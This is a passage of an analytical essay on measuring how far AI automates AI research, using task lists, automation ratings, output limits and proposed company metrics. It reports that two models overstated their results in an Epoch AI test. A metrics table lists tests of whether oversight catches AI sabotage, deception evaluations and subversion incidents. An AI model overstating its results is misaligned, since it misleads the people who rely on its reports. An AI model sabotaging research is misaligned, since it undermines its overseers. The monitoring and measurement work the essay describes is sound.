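A forecaster who is unsure which side is right should give the signal less weight. Suppose that if broad automation drives takeoff, churn has the original 0.30 chance of rising under a fast takeoff and 0.15 under a slow one, but that if research drives takeoff, the chance is 0.15 under either. A forecaster who considers the two views equally likely would then put the chance of a signal under a fast takeoff at 0.225. Seeing the signal would raise their probability of a fast takeoff to 60 percent instead of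 67, even before any allowance for delay.

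## Tracking tasks inside AI research

Forecasters who expect automated AI research to drive takeoff need to know how the staff of a few companies spend their time, but national statistics can't show this. If 50,000 Americans work on software for the most advanced AI, the Current Population Survey would include only about 14 of them each month. AI companies' usage reports mostly describe what customers do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this takes evidence from inside the companies.

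### Epoch AI's task list

The closest occupation in O*NET is "computer and information research scientists", which has 15 tasks. The first is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) points out that this could describe almost everything an AI engineer does. If a researcher stops writing training code and starts supervising AI agents that write it, their working day is very different, but they are still analysing problems that involve software, so measured churn would be zero.

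In June 2026, Epoch AI proposed a list of over sixty tasks in six categories that follow the stages of a research project. One category, "Run", covers carrying out training runs and keeping AI systems available to the public. Its three parts are monitoring runs, operating the hardware, and keeping the public service reliable. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times. It divided tasks more finely where they need "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about how well AI can do them.

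Epoch AI also rated how far current AI automates each task:

| Rating | AI's part in the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Occasional help, such as looking things up or polishing a write-up |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person does most of it and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large parts under close direction |
| 4 | Does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves |
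| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Anthropic has since applied this scale to its own research. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), it sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. In August, about 26 percent of the work was rated 4, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was rated at least 3, and nothing was rated 5. Because Claude was grading its own contribution, outside researchers should regrade a sample.

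Epoch AI acknowledges that its ratings are subjective. A count of automated tasks also depends on how finely the list divides the work. Splitting one automated coding task into six would raise the count from 1 of 60 tasks to 6 of 65 without changing what anyone does.

New tasks and tasks that AI makes unnecessary are a harder problem. Epoch AI's example is writing a memo to summarise results, which AI systems may not need to do if they can share results in other ways. This task could keep a low rating for years without slowing research. Epoch AI also warns that AI might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, in which case a list of human tasks would miss the most important changes.

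*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive AI agents were already working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees have responded by taking on what it calls "meta-work", which includes building tools to keep track of the agents and monitoring what they do. A task list from 2024 would probably not have included this work.

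### Why a share of automated tasks misleads

Suppose a research team spends 90 percent of its time on tasks that AI can take over, and 10 percent choosing which experiments to run. Every project needs both kinds of work, one after the other. If AI takes over a share x of the original working time and does that work s times as fast as people did, the team's output, as a multiple of what it was before, is

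output = 1 ÷ ((1 − x) + x ÷ s)

| Share of time automated | Output if AI is 10 times as fast | Output if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

If AI automates tasks that took 90 percent of research time, output can rise at most tenfold, however fast the AI is, because people still take as long as before to choose the experiments. Automating 95 percent doubles the maximum to twentyfold. New work for people lowers the maximum. If 90 percent is automated but checking the AI's results takes people another 10 percent of the original time, output can rise at most fivefold.

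In Davidson's model, 1 ÷ (1 − x) is a minimum rather than a maximum, because plentiful work on some tasks partly makes up for scarce work on others. For example, a team that can run thousands of experiments may not need to choose them so carefully. Real research probably falls in between.

Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, according to Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR. Kwa doesn't take this to mean eight times as much research, but calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree.

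According to a comment on Kwa's post, useful code output can't more than double if half the job isn't coding and can't be sped up. By the same reasoning, an eightfold rise in useful output would mean that coding used to take up at least seven-eighths of the job, which is hard to believe. More likely, some of the extra code is worth less, or researchers now use code in place of other work. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, favours the first explanation. Its guess is that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value.

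Faster researchers don't speed up AI progress in proportion either, because experiments also need computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast for overall progress to double. It puts the figure implied by the AI Futures Project's forecasting model at about eight times, and by Anthropic's own statements at about 40. A tenfold gain in researchers' speed would therefore more than double progress under the first two estimates, but not under the one implied by Anthropic's statements.

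### Fourteen metrics

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects. The last column gives their view of how commercially or politically sensitive the data would be.

| Metric | What it measures | Who could supply it | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research evaluations | How well AI does research tasks by itself | Companies, outside evaluators | Low |
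| Comparison trials | AI alone, people alone and mixed teams on the same tasks | Companies, outside evaluators | Low to moderate |
| Oversight tests | How often a company's checks catch an AI told to sabotage research | Companies | Low to moderate |
| Misalignment evaluations | Whether AI tends to deceive, cheat or sabotage | Companies, outside evaluators | Low to moderate |
| Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the computation needed for a given score | Companies, outside researchers | Low to moderate |
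| Staff surveys | AI use, time saved and changes in daily tasks | Companies | Low |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run | Companies | High |
| Researcher time | Share of time spent on each activity | Companies | Low to moderate |
| Defects in AI's work | Share of outputs with errors, by level of human review | Companies | Moderate to high |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to undermine research | Companies | Moderate to high |
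| Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Companies, partly public profiles | Moderate to high |
| Use of computing power | Split between training, experiments, internal use and customers | Companies, rough outside estimates | High |
| Capital share | Computing costs as a share of research spending | Companies | Moderate |
| Permission lists | What AI may do without human approval | Companies | Moderate to high |

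Data on how researchers spend their time comes closest to measuring task churn. Chan and colleagues suggest that software could classify what is on a researcher's screen into activities such as designing experiments, writing code, directing AI assistants and reviewing their output. Companies could use the resulting shares of time directly in the formula for share-weighted change.

Chan and colleagues would report the mean and median share of time for each activity. Opposite changes by different people would cancel out in these figures, so companies should calculate churn for each person and then average the results. The software would not record time a researcher spends thinking about a problem on the walk home. A change in company priorities could also shift people's time without any automation.

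Staff surveys are cheaper. One suggested question is how the respondent's daily tasks have shifted because of AI, which is almost a definition of churn. But people may not report gains on a task they no longer consider part of their job, and questions about a fixed set of tasks miss new ones. In a May review, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's staff survey provided little information about risk, partly because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. The same month, METR (2026) described a larger survey of AI use in which people divide their working time between activities and report how much they use AI for each. Repeating it with the same people would give a churn rate.

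Task churn is making it harder to run trials that compare work with and without AI. When METR (2026) tried to measure how much AI speeds up software developers, 30 to 50 percent of them said they were keeping some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. The trial therefore missed some of the tasks where AI helps most.

Chan and colleagues warn that many of their metrics show automation only after it has happened, and that removing the last bottleneck could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the numbers, as in the earlier example's jump from 90 to 95 percent. A time record would at least show what the bottleneck is, because staff would spend a growing share of their week on it.

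### Three pieces of recent evidence

The most detailed evidence on research acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4.

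*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. If the central estimates of the acceleration and of AI's share of it are both right, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Task records could improve the 80 percent figure more than any other. With monthly records for each team, METR could check whether the teams that handed more work to AI sped up more, and whether the speedup came after the handover. Anthropic's automation ratings already help a little. They show that Claude led less than 1 percent of research work in February 2026, so AI-led research can't explain an acceleration that began the previous autumn, though AI assistance may have contributed. This fits METR's view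 that other factors played a larger part in late 2025. The estimate may not apply to research outside the well-specified tasks that benchmarks cover, and time records would also show how much research those tasks make up.

They would also help with a problem in measuring speed-ups. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated in 2026 that AI had made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. It attributes some of the increase to people moving to work where AI helps more. A speed-up measured on the new mix of work will overstate the gain on the old mix. A comment on Redwood Research's blog similarly objects that measuring the share of work done by AI ignores how AI changes the work a company chooses to do.

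Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether AI models could do one difficult part of research, inventing a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2 percent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results don't show whether they could have invented it.

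This is compatible with METR's finding. AI could double the pace of research by writing code and running experiments while people still have most of the important ideas. How much the weakness matters depends on how much of their time people spend inventing methods, which the test doesn't measure. If they spend 5 percent, AI could in principle raise output twentyfold before inventing methods becomes the only bottleneck. At 40 percent, the limit is two and a half times. The same question applies to a November test, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, in which six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

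The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, put more weight on the acceleration. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. The update and METR's assessment probably rely on some of the same facts, so they aren't fully independent evidence.

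Task records could show whether the acceleration is likely to continue. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the forecaster Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's automation ratings and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Such forecasts depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. If the share of work that Claude leads went from 1 to 26 percent in six months, a straight line gives 51 percent by February 2027, while an S-shaped logistic curve gives 92 percent. Monthly ratings would soon show which curve fits better, and ratings for each task would show whether the remaining work is similar to what Claude already leads or consists mainly of things AI does badly, such as inventing methods.

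### Secrecy and regular reporting

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore know that METR saw nothing likely to stop the acceleration, but they can't check its reasons.

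The company's own summaries can also leave out a lot. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. If Anthropic had published the same indicator every quarter, readers could have judged how close it was to that threshold.

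Task allocation is one of the easier things to disclose. Chan and colleagues rate its sensitivity as low to moderate and that of computing power use as high, although a detailed breakdown of tasks could reveal a company's strategy. A competitor would learn little from knowing how much of their time Anthropic's researchers spend reviewing AI's work, but much more from knowing which experiments they review.

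A quarterly report could therefore give the average share of staff time and the average automation rating for each of Epoch AI's six categories, along with the average churn per person. It should include the time spent on tasks that weren't on the list a year earlier, since a fixed list would hide meta-work. An outside evaluator could hold the figures for individual tasks. The survey would not have to be large. If 200 researchers reply and the share of their time spent on a category has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

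Companies may be tempted to understate automation to avoid regulation, or to overstate it to impress investors, so their figures need checking. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators could compare a sample of survey answers with calendars, code records and agents' logs.

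Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect the more sensitive metrics in confidence and publish industry-wide totals. This protects secrets only if enough companies take part, because with only two, each could subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's. Totals would also hide a company far ahead of the rest, which is the one that matters most for a takeoff that starts in research. The government would therefore still need each company's figures.
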